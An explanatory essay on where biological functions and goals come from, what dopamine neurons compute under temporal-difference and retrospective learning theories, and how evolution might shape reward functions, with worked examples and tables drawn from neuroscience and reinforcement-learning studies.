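A woman on hunger strike feels hunger, which functions to prompt her to eat, but she refuses food because she wants a government to release a prisoner. Her refusal does not help to maintain her body. Mossio and colleagues define the goals of a self-maintaining system as the states in which it can continue to exist, and the prisoner's release is not one of those states. Boris may say that evolution gave her the brain with which she formed this goal. That explains how she can have goals at all, but not why she has the goal of freeing this prisoner.

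On Garson's theory, the functions of different parts can also conflict, and so can the functions of a single part. In an addict, for example, the brain's reward system might have both the evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex and the acquired function of pursuing cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg thinks such conflicts are a reason to reject the theory. Garson considers them an interesting result, and compares his theory to a theory of belief, which is no worse for implying that people can hold contradictory beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicting functions, because selection can work at more than one level. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, competition between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while competition between groups selects against them.

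If he is right, it is incomplete to describe an addict's reward system as simply broken, because it may be failing at one function while performing another. Saying that it performs a function does not imply that addiction is good for the addict.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we can tell what the hunger striker wants by treating her as a rational agent, working out what she would do given her beliefs and desires, and seeing whether she does it. He calls this the *intentional stance*. On his view, if it predicts her behaviour reliably and no simpler description would do as well, then she has the goal, and we do not need to find a further fact inside her that makes this true. By the same test, a stone does not want to reach the ground, because physics already predicts its fall more simply.

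Dennett does not think that such goals are fictions. The pattern in someone's behaviour exists whether or not anybody notices it, although only an observer who takes the intentional stance can see it. On his view, a chess computer and a macaque can both have goals, and he described natural selection in the same way, as "Mother Nature" with her reasons. If he is right, Boris has no ground for saying that only evolution has goals. But we learn little about what goes on inside a system by taking the stance, since it works just as well for Mayr's warbler, which need not represent winter at all. A goal identified this way is close to a behavioural objective, with the added requirement that attributing it makes prediction easier.

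### Flies, food or small dark things

Even where evolution does give a mechanism a function, it is not obvious how specific that function is. Frogs catch flies by snapping at them. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view, and frogs will also snap at pellets tossed past them. The function of the snapping could be to catch flies, to catch food, or to catch small dark moving things.

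Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle exactly what a mechanism is for. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things will eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Selection could not have favoured either frog, so a history of selection cannot determine whether the snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. Fodor was criticising attempts to explain what a brain state represents by what it is for, but if he is right, functions themselves are less definite than they seemed.

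Part of the answer comes from Elliott Sober's example of a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. In the same way, we can disregard any feature of flies that made no difference to the frogs. Fodor's problem remains, though, because several features did make a difference. The flies' small size, dark color and movement made the frogs snap, and their nutrients kept the frogs alive.

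Millikan replies by considering what happens after the frog snaps. The frog's stomach could do its job only if the tongue brought back food, and the prey's darkness provided no nourishment. The signal in the frog's brain therefore stands for frog food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

Neander looked at what the detecting cells do. A frog that snaps at a pellet may be perfectly healthy, and a vet who examined its visual system would find no damage. Its detector has responded to a small dark moving thing, which is what it is for. She pointed out that biologists describe a trait's functions in terms of both its immediate and its later effects. In her example, a trait in an antelope changes the structure of its haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake, which lets it live on higher ground. All three effects are functions of the trait, and selection favoured the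 trait for the whole series.

Millikan and Neander can therefore agree about everything that happened in the pond, but they disagree about which effect determines what the frog's brain represents. Neander's series shows that someone who only wants to know what the snapping is for doesn't have to choose, as long as they say which step they mean. Fodor is right that the history doesn't single out one description as correct.

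The macaque's reward response to sugar has a similar series of effects. By responding to sweetness, it brings in calories, which help the macaque to survive and so lead to more copies of its genes. The fig full of sweetener triggers the response without providing the calories. The response has succeeded if it is for detecting sweetness, but failed if it is for obtaining calories.

Neander's approach favours sweetness as the function of the part that responds to taste, and would give a different function to a part that responded to energy arriving in the gut. Millikan's favours calories, because the rest of the body needed them. Survival and gene copies are poor answers to a question about reward in particular, because the heart and the liver promoted them too. Anna's claim that the dopamine system is for survival is true in this distant sense, but it is almost as true of many other parts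 of the body.

The same ambiguity affects Boris's use of derived functions. Whether the self-stimulating rat's habit has a derived function depends on whether learning is for bringing reward or for helping rats to survive and breed. Selection could have favoured learning for both effects, with reward as the means to survival and breeding, so evolution alone does not determine whether the habit is a success or a mistake.

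Dennett thought that nothing else decides what a mechanism is for either. He imagined an American drinks machine, built to accept quarters, that is shipped to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting the Panamanian coin would be an error in New York, but it is the machine's function in Panama once the new owners have chosen the machine for that job. The function need not have changed at any exact moment. He made the same point with zoo frogs whose keepers feed them by launching pellets past them. After enough generations in which pellets kept the frogs alive, snapping at pellets would no longer be a mistake, but no particular frog would be the first for which it was correct.

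### What remains of Boris's claim

Boris's strongest case combines the traditional theory with derived functions, which let him trace the rat's habit and the kitten's synapses back to evolved capacities. He still has to say what those capacities are for, and the answer may be indefinite. If Garson is right, Boris is wrong about where the functions of habits and synapses come from, because selection within a single life gives them those functions directly. On the organisational account, not even the heart gets its function from evolution. Evolution explains how bodies with hearts came to exist, but the heart has its function because of how the body works now. For Dennett, evolution is one of several processes in which an observer can find purposes.

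It seems hard to deny that without evolution there would be no rats to form habits and no hunger strikers to form goals. But there would be no pocket calculators either, and it would be strange to conclude that evolution, rather than an engineer, gave calculators the function of doing sums.

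## What does the dopamine system compute?

An engineer can work out what a calculator computes by pressing its keys and reading the display, without knowing where its function comes from. Neuroscientists have studied dopamine neurons in a similar way, by controlling which rewards an animal gets and when, and recording how the neurons respond.

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons lie in two parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They are few, but their fibres spread widely through the frontal cortex and the striatum, a large structure below the cortex that helps to select actions. In the striatum, many of these fibres end on the same neuronal spines as fibres from the cortex, so dopamine could change how strongly the cortex drives the striatum. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward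 signal to both regions, and some researchers think that this signal also trains a second learning system in the cortex.

### Learning before the reward arrives

The standard account of the signal comes from machine learning. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. The method estimates each situation's value, the future reward that a learner can expect from it. A learner could wait for all of that reward and then correct its estimate, but it would have to remember for a long time which estimate to correct. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one. If the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, the reward prediction error is

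δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the learner then corrects its earlier prediction:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, a number between zero and one. A positive error means things are going better than V(s) implied. This can happen before any reward arrives, because V(s′) may be higher than V(s).

Suppose a drop of juice worth 1 follows a tone. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the tone's value starts at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so the silence before it keeps a value of about zero. The experimenter gives the juice on the first three trials and withholds it on the fourth.

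| Trial | Tone's value before | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On the second trial, for example, the tone raises the learner's expected reward from 0 to 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5. The juice is then worth 1 when the learner expected 0.5, which gives another error of 0.5. As training goes on, the error at the juice shrinks and the error at the tone grows. If the juice doesn't come, the error is negative.

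### Monkeys and juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared these errors with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the burst followed the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time.

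Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways, depending on the experiment. They responded to a piece of apple much as they did to juice, but not to a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth. They also fired the first few times the monkeys saw a new object, although the monkeys had not learned to expect a reward from it. To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues had to give their model a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light came on, and they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain tracks such intervals.

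The same formula explains *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a light already predicts food, and an experimenter then presents a sound together with the light before the same food, the rats learn almost nothing about the sound. The sound comes just as close to the food as the light does, so closeness in time is not enough for learning. On the temporal-difference account, the rats don't learn about the sound because the light has already reduced the prediction error to zero when the food arrives.

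These findings show that the neurons' output resembles δ, but not how the neurons calculate it. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida (2017), in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error*, still considered this unclear after two decades of research. The findings also don't show that the bursts cause learning, since the bursts might merely accompany it.

### Adding the missing error

Blocking gave researchers a way to test whether dopamine activity causes learning. If rats fail to learn about the second cue because their dopamine neurons don't respond to the reward, making those neurons fire when the reward arrives should restore learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) did this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using genetically modified rats whose dopamine neurons responded to laser light from a fibre in the brain.

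The rats first spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant sugar water at a port. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the sugar was the same as before. In the experimental group, a one-second train of 20 laser pulses activated the dopamine neurons each time the sugar arrived. One control group received the same laser treatment but lacked the genetic modification that made these neurons respond to the laser. Another had the modification but received the stimulation between trials. The next day, the researchers presented the light alone, without sugar. On the first trial, the experimental rats spent more time at the port than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

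Steinberg and colleagues also tried to prevent a negative error. In one experiment they replaced the sugar with water, and in another they gave the rats nothing. Rats normally stop coming to the port under these conditions. Those whose dopamine neurons the laser activated at the usual time of the reward came less than before, but much more than the other rats. A day later, with the laser off, they were still quicker than the others to enter the port.

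Steinberg and colleagues concluded that the stimulation had acted as a prediction error. The rats would also poke their noses into a hole to get it, so they might simply have enjoyed it. To test whether the stimulation made the sugar itself more attractive, the researchers paired it with one of two flavours of sugar water and later let the rats choose. The rats drank the two flavours equally, which suggested that it had not.

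These experiments are good evidence that a burst of dopamine can cause learning, but they don't show what the rats learned. A rat that goes to the port when the light comes on may have learned that the light is valuable, or that the light means sugar. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments designed to separate these possibilities. Cues that came before the stimulated dopamine did not gain value, although the update rule above implies that the extra error should have raised their value directly. Instead, the rats associated these cues with whatever followed, even another cue with no value.

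Monkeys, by contrast, came to prefer a picture that preceded juice and stimulation to one that preceded the same juice alone, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019). This looks like a gain in the picture's value. The results are hard to interpret partly because choices and port visits are indirect evidence of value. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that most stimulation experiments had measured behaviour rather than how the neurons that receive dopamine represent value.

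### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine does not signal a prediction error even in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence that it does had seemed strongest. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what caused it, and dopamine signals the causal association between the two.

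*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) gives the equations of their model. Every cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner registers how strong the trace is at that moment, and it compares the average of these readings with the trace's average over all moments:

backward association = average trace at rewards − average trace at all times

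Suppose the trace of a tone averages 0.6 when juice arrives and 0.1 over the whole session. The association is the difference, 0.5. If the experimenter adds an equal number of juice drops at times when the trace is 0.1, the average trace when juice arrives falls to 0.35 and the association falls to 0.25.

Looking back from rewards can give a different impression from looking forward from cues. If nine rewards in ten follow a tone, the tone seems a good candidate for their cause. But if tones are ten times as common as rewards, only 9 per cent of tones lead to a reward. An animal could convert one figure into the other if it also knew how common tones and rewards were. Under both theories, dopamine can respond to a cue that reliably comes before a reward, so the original monkey experiments are consistent with either.

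They do differ on the spacing of rewards. Suppose one group of mice gets a tone and a reward every minute for an hour, and another gets them every ten minutes. With a constant learning rate, temporal-difference learning implies that the first group should learn more, since it has 60 pairings and the second has six. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn about the same amount in a fixed time, however many pairings they have. The learning rate rises in proportion to the interval, so if α were 0.05 with a reward every minute, it would be 0.5 with a reward every ten minutes. In the retrospective model, this happens because memory traces fade more slowly when rewards are further apart, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains.

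This is a problem for standard versions of temporal-difference learning, but perhaps doesn't refute them, because the formula for δ doesn't determine α. A defender can let α grow with the interval between rewards. That would fit the results, but the defender would still have to explain why α depends on the interval in the brain.

The retrospective and temporal-difference accounts also disagree about free rewards. Mice that have learned that an odour precedes water lick less at the odour once they also get free water at other times, even though the odour predicts its own water as well as before. On the retrospective account, the odour's association has weakened, as in the example with the added juice. On the temporal-difference account, the free water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting and the error at the odour is smaller, even if the odour's value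 stays the same. This explains the reduced licking only if licking depends on the error at the odour and not just on its value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that it does, because licking in such experiments follows dopamine and not value. The argument needs an extra assumption about how predictions lead to licking. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) criticises an older family of learning models for leaving that step unspecified.

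To test the theories against each other, Qian and colleagues gave some mice the extra water without warning and others the same water after a second odour. Unannounced water weakened the response to the first odour more. They took this as support for forward prediction, since a mouse that always gets a warning has little reason to expect water while it waits. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the mice may have treated the two odours as alike. Every reward would then still have followed "an odour", so retrospective learning would also have protected the original association. This explanation is reasonable but needs independent support, for example from a test of whether mice confuse the two odours in other tasks.

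### Errors about actions and neutral cues

Other researchers accept that some dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors but think others signal something else. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded strongly to reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part, hardly responded to reward but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

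Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal in the tail is an *action prediction error*:

action prediction error = action taken − strength with which the situation predicted it

If a mouse turns left when it hears low tones, and that turn was predicted with a strength of 0.2, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After long practice, the strength may be 0.9 and the error only 0.1. The signal is called value-free because the formula doesn't include reward.

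When a mouse repeats a correct response to the same sound, the two kinds of error should change in opposite directions. The action error should shrink because the turn becomes more predictable, while the reward prediction error at the sound should grow because the mouse comes to expect more reward after it. Greenstreet and colleagues found both changes, each in the expected brain region. The tail signal also shrank over training, and changes in the animals' speed or turning did not account for this. When they replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again even though the mice made the same movement. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it.

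They then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice made their choices. Over the session, this made a mouse more likely to choose one side, though it did not push the mouse to that side on the stimulated trial itself.

A learner that used only action prediction errors would fail at this task, because it would start by choosing at random and then learn to repeat those choices. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, such a learner did fail, while one with reward prediction errors succeeded and one with both learned faster still. They propose that the reward system learns which actions earn rewards and the tail then stores those actions as habits. Consistent with this, silencing the tail's output neurons made little difference early in training but affected choices once the mice performed above roughly 65 per cent. Nine mice that had lost the dopamine neurons projecting to the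 tail also learned more slowly than five control mice and ended up performing worse. The account is incomplete because dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, as Greenstreet and colleagues saw in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may be responsible.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found a different departure from the standard account. They first presented rats with one neutral cue followed by another, with no reward. Since neither cue was worth anything, the reward prediction error should have been zero throughout. Yet dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and in another part of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. When the rats later learned about rewards, it also tracked errors in predicting those. A defender of the standard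 account could say that new events are slightly rewarding in themselves, and point to the monkeys' response to new objects. But that answer could explain any result unless someone can measure how rewarding a new event is independently of the dopamine it releases.

Some recent results support revising the formula rather than replacing it. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options while the hidden state that determined their rewards switched without warning. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens best matched models in which the mouse updates its beliefs about that state. These models still use a reward prediction error, but the value in the formula depends on what the animal believes as well as what it sees.

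Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that neurons projecting to different areas have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity, and that many of these patterns don't resemble reward prediction errors. The resemblance is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. It also varies among individual neurons. In the normal rats of *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), 13 of 44 dopamine neurons changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards and only seven did after omitted ones, although the group as a whole showed the pattern expected of reward prediction errors.

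In their review, Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new paradigm in which researchers will either substantially improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. Costa also led the study with neutral cues, so he is not an impartial judge. But they also call the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The safest conclusion at present is that δ describes some dopamine neurons well in many simple tasks but is not what the dopamine system as a whole computes.

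### Is the error an objective?

Suppose for now that the standard formula is correct. Boris can point out that it has no term for survival. Anna might look for an objective in it anyway, and the obvious candidate is δ, because the neurons seem to signal it.

But δ is a poor candidate for the objective. In the table, the error when the juice arrives gets smaller as learning succeeds, although the juice is as good as ever. If a macaque's objective were to have large positive errors, it would benefit from forgetting where the figs were, because finding each one would then be a surprise.

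In *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning*, Aquili (2014) makes a better suggestion, that the system "appears to minimize errors in the prediction of reward". The objective would then be accurate prediction, which the learning rule improves. This holds only while the signal is the difference between what happens and what the animal predicted. Suppose a laser or a drug produces an error of 1 on every trial, whatever the animal expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the cue rises to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, and so on without limit. The animal's predictions get worse, and the learning rule never corrects them. Some researchers have modelled addiction in this way, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that the idea is much disputed.

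### A rule without a landscape

Even with the correct error signal, temporal-difference learning does not work by gradient descent on inaccuracy. In fact, as Etienne Barnard showed in 1993, its updates are in general not the gradient of any fixed function. A small example shows why. Let a light come before the tone, and the tone before the juice. The average changes are then

ΔV(light) = α[V(tone) − V(light)]

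ΔV(tone) = α[1 − V(tone)]

The two changes can't both be downhill steps on the same smooth cost function J. For any smooth function of two variables, the slope along the first variable depends on the second exactly as much as the slope along the second depends on the first. If such a J existed, raising V(tone) by 0.1 would therefore affect the light's update as much as raising V(light) by 0.1 affects the tone's. But raising V(tone) by 0.1 increases the light's update by 0.1α, while raising V(light) leaves the tone's update unchanged.

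The asymmetry arises because temporal-difference learning updates the light's value using the tone's, but not the reverse. Suppose the tone has the correct value of 1 and the light still has a value of 0. Gradient descent on the squared difference between the two values would raise the light's value but also lower the tone's, even though the tone's was already correct. Temporal-difference learning raises the light's value and leaves the tone's unchanged.

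Clara may see this as proof that there is no objective here. That doesn't follow. Bredenberg and Savin's condition for lowering a loss requires only that a change point at least partly downhill, and these changes do. Let a and b be the amounts by which the light's and the tone's values differ from the correct value of 1. For small steps, the sum of squares a² + b² changes by

−2α(a² − ab + b²)

which is negative unless both predictions are already correct. The two predictions taken together therefore get more accurate at every step, although not by the steepest route. One of them can still get worse for a while. If the light's value is 0.5 and the tone's is still zero, the light's value at first falls.

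The updates also lower other measures of inaccuracy, such as one that counts the light's squared error three times as much as the tone's, or any other multiple below four. Accuracy is therefore an objective in the sense that learning improves it, but the learning rule doesn't determine exactly how to measure it.

More generally, temporal-difference learning converges to the true values if the learner keeps a separate value for every situation, visits each one often enough and gradually reduces its learning rate. A learner with fewer adjustable weights than situations usually can't represent all the true values. But if its predictions are weighted sums and it learns from the situations its own behaviour leads to, it still settles on weights that minimise a definite quantity, roughly the part of the mismatch between successive predictions that the weights could represent.

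Outside such conditions, learning can make the predictions steadily less accurate. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has an example in which two situations share a single weight w. The first has the value w and the second 2w. There are no rewards, so w should be zero, but the learner updates only when it moves from the first situation to the second. If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and w rises to 1.4. The next update takes it to 1.96, and it keeps growing by 40 per cent with each update.

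A brain can hardly keep a separate value for every situation an animal might meet. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone whether dopamine-driven learning reliably improves some measure of accuracy. It depends on how the brain represents situations and which experiences it learns from.

Schultz and colleagues suggest that an animal could also use the same error to choose actions, by repeating those that turned out better than expected. If its predictions are accurate and it adjusts the probabilities of its actions in the right proportions, these adjustments follow, on average, the gradient of expected total reward. So learning which actions to take could have reward as its objective, even though learning to predict follows no gradient. Learning from the action prediction error, by contrast, makes a mouse's actions more predictable, and any habit can do that, whether good or bad.

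### Objectives as a research tool

Blake Richards and colleagues make a more practical case for objective functions in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). Engineers specify an artificial neural network's objective function, learning rule and architecture, and training then sets the individual connections. Richards and colleagues propose that neuroscientists study brains in terms of the same three components, because listing what each neuron responds to may never explain how a large circuit learns.

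The history of dopamine research gives their proposal some support. The temporal-difference account explained why the neurons' firing dips at the exact moment when an expected drop of juice fails to arrive. The idea that dopamine signals prediction errors also led Steinberg and colleagues to test whether a laser could undo blocking. Someone who believed only that dopamine is involved in pleasure would have had no reason to expect that it could. And the standard account was specific enough that the results with neutral cues and widely spaced rewards counted against it.

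A learning rule can improve an objective without following its gradient, so Barnard's result does not refute the proposal. But the result does mean that a neuroscientist who has found the brain's learning rule can't assume the rule comes from a single cost function. Nothing in the monkey experiments requires a neuron that represents the accuracy of the monkey's predictions, either.

The formula for δ also doesn't specify which events count as rewards. The reward term, r, comes from elsewhere in the brain, and an animal that found gravel rewarding would learn where to find it by the same rule.

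## Where do the brain's rewards come from?

Selection tends to remove reward functions that would make a macaque seek out gravel, but it may not favor one that copies fitness. Such a function would give the macaque nothing for eating a fig and one point for each infant it produced. In simulations, learners with rewards of this kind can do badly, even when they are judged by fitness itself.

### Choosing a reward function

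Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the origin of rewards as a search problem. Take a learner with a fixed method of learning, and a set R of reward functions that it could have. We pick one of them, r, and put the learner into an environment chosen at random from those it might be born into. It learns from r all its life and leaves a history h, a record of everything it met and did. A fitness function F then scores that history, for instance by counting offspring. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest expected score:

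r* = arg max E[F(h)], for r in R

The expectation E averages over the possible environments and over the chance events of each life. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the search for r* the *optimal reward problem*. The learner never sees F. It tries to collect as much reward from r as it can, and F is used only to choose between reward functions.

R includes the reward function that copies fitness, so r* can't do worse than that one. To find out whether it does better, Singh and his co-authors simulated a learner on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one whenever the learner ate. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and gave each one the learning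 rate and the amount of exploration that suited it best. The winner gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row includes a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one that simply copied fitness had a thirst penalty. When the penalty was too large, the learner spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

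*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports a far larger difference. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. It could see a worm only after reaching it, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its moves using a model of the world that left out where it had already looked, so it kept expecting food in places where it had found food before. In a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm on average. A bird that got zero reward for everything moved at random and ate about 60.

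With the best reward function, the bird got about 409 worms. The function gave 0.147 for eating and a bonus of up to 0.989 for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. This bonus was 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The bonus was therefore zero for repeating an action from the previous step and about 0.89 for repeating one from ten steps before.

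Only eating counted towards fitness, but a bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one with no reward at all, because it didn't understand how worms appeared. If it had, it could have planned a good route using the reward for eating. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make the same point about people. Someone who fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by aiming only to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone else gains an evolutionary advantage by also caring about intermediate things such as eating and sex.

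The best reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as its surroundings. The experiments do not show that any real animal has the best one, since selection can only act on variants that arise. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the argument requires only that some reward functions increase fitness more than others.

### Death as the only teacher

In these experiments a programmer wrote down F and ranked the reward functions by it, but nature has no such programmer. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Ackley says in *Out of Control* that he was looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and decided it was death.

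Their simulated creatures lived among plants they could eat, carnivores, walls, and trees in which they could hide. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The *action network* turned what the creature sensed into a move, and the *evaluation network* turned it into a number for how good the situation was. The action network changed with experience, while the evaluation network stayed the same for life. After each move, the creature calculated

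reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

and became more likely to repeat the move if the result was positive, and less likely if it was negative. Selection would tend to remove evaluation networks that gave high scores to carnivores.

This reinforcement looks like the prediction error δ without its reward term or discount factor, so the evaluation network acts as a value function. Singh and colleagues remark that Ackley and Littman evolved *secondary* rewards directly, the kind that other animals have to learn. The simulation still shows how a standard for good and bad could arise inside a creature without anyone supplying it.

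Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one. They published no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with their own settings and ran each type of creature 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run. They measured how long each population took to die out.

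| Creatures with | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

The combination of evolution and learning again lasted longest, but only 6 per cent longer than learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Two thousand steps may be too short to judge evolution, since successful individuals in Ackley's world could live for 25,000. Even so, the original result looks less impressive than its reputation suggests.

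### Why rewards follow nearby cues

An animal that could count its own descendants would still learn little from doing so about how to behave. Suppose a female macaque eats 20,000 meals in her life and raises four infants. She eats many of those meals years before her first infant is born, and some of her grandchildren are born after she dies. Her brain cannot work out from four births which meals helped. Her senses constantly supply far more information, but as *Learning and evolution* points out, it shows only very indirectly how she should change her behaviour to increase her fitness.

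Natural selection can favour a taste that improves reproductive success even when the effect is too small for any individual to detect. If macaques with a taste for sweetness raise one per cent more offspring on average, the taste can spread over many generations. Macaques that inherit it then get immediate feedback on each piece of fruit. Singh and colleagues write that evolved rewards convert "distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior". Sex is more closely linked to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

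Natural selection and learning also adapt animals to different facts. Sugar supplied energy in every forest where the macaque's ancestors lived, so natural selection could build in a reward for sweetness. The location of ripe figs changes from week to week and differs from one macaque to the next, so each macaque has to learn it.

### What genes can refer to

Not every useful cue can become a built-in reward, because genes have to build something that detects it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that this rules out most of the things people care about. His argument runs roughly as follows:

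1. Genes can specify a receptor for sugar and connect it to reward circuits, because sugar molecules always have the same shape and the nerves from the tongue always enter the brain in the same place.
2. An animal forms a concept such as "fig" or "my sister" by learning, and which neurons end up representing it depends on that animal's experience.
3. Genes would need to know in advance where those neurons are in order to connect them to reward.
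4. Therefore genes cannot directly make a learned concept rewarding.

Reproductive success would be a concept of this sort, and most animals presumably never form it. So even if information about fitness arrived in time to learn from, there would be no obvious way to connect it to dopamine neurons.

The third step is a little too strong, because learning does not put concepts in completely arbitrary places. In most people, for example, the region that responds most to faces is in about the same part of the brain, so genes might be able to roughly target some kinds of concept. But targeting the concept of a particular sister would take much more precision than targeting faces in general.

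Simple built-in signals can still lead to complicated wants. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes (2021) proposes that most of the brain, including the cortex and the striatum, starts out as useless to the animal as an artificial network with random weights. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, thirst and temperature, contain circuits that work from birth. In mice, one such circuit detects birds overhead and triggers running. These two regions train the rest of the brain by sending it signals. Some signals are rewards for things like tasty food, while others teach a particular circuit a specific skill, such as flinching at the right time.

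On this account, no gene needs to refer to figs. When the macaque eats one, its innate circuits respond to the sweetness, and the learning parts of its brain connect that response with whatever they were representing at the time. Afterwards, the sight or thought of a fig is attractive in itself. Mayr's gosling becomes attached to its mother in a similar way.

In a post, Byrnes estimated that as much as 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He found this less surprising because the brain can hold roughly 10,000 times as much information as the genome. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and a brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold over 15,000 times as much even at one bit per synapse. But this difference shows only that genes can't list every connection. A short set of instructions can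 still build an elaborate circuit, just as a short program can draw an elaborate picture. Byrnes had not looked far into the evidence and called the idea a working assumption. He later added a warning that the post contained important errors, although he still accepted much of its overall picture.

Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that if patterns of activity do compete and multiply inside a brain, some of those patterns could be reward functions, and new rewards could then evolve within one lifetime. This is as hypothetical as the rest of their proposal.

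### Hunger and set points

A fig is worth more to a hungry macaque than to a full one. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that this is because bodily needs create drives, such as hunger, and whatever reduces a drive is rewarding. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned the idea into a reinforcement-learning model in 2014. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, and reward is how much closer an outcome brings the body to its set points.

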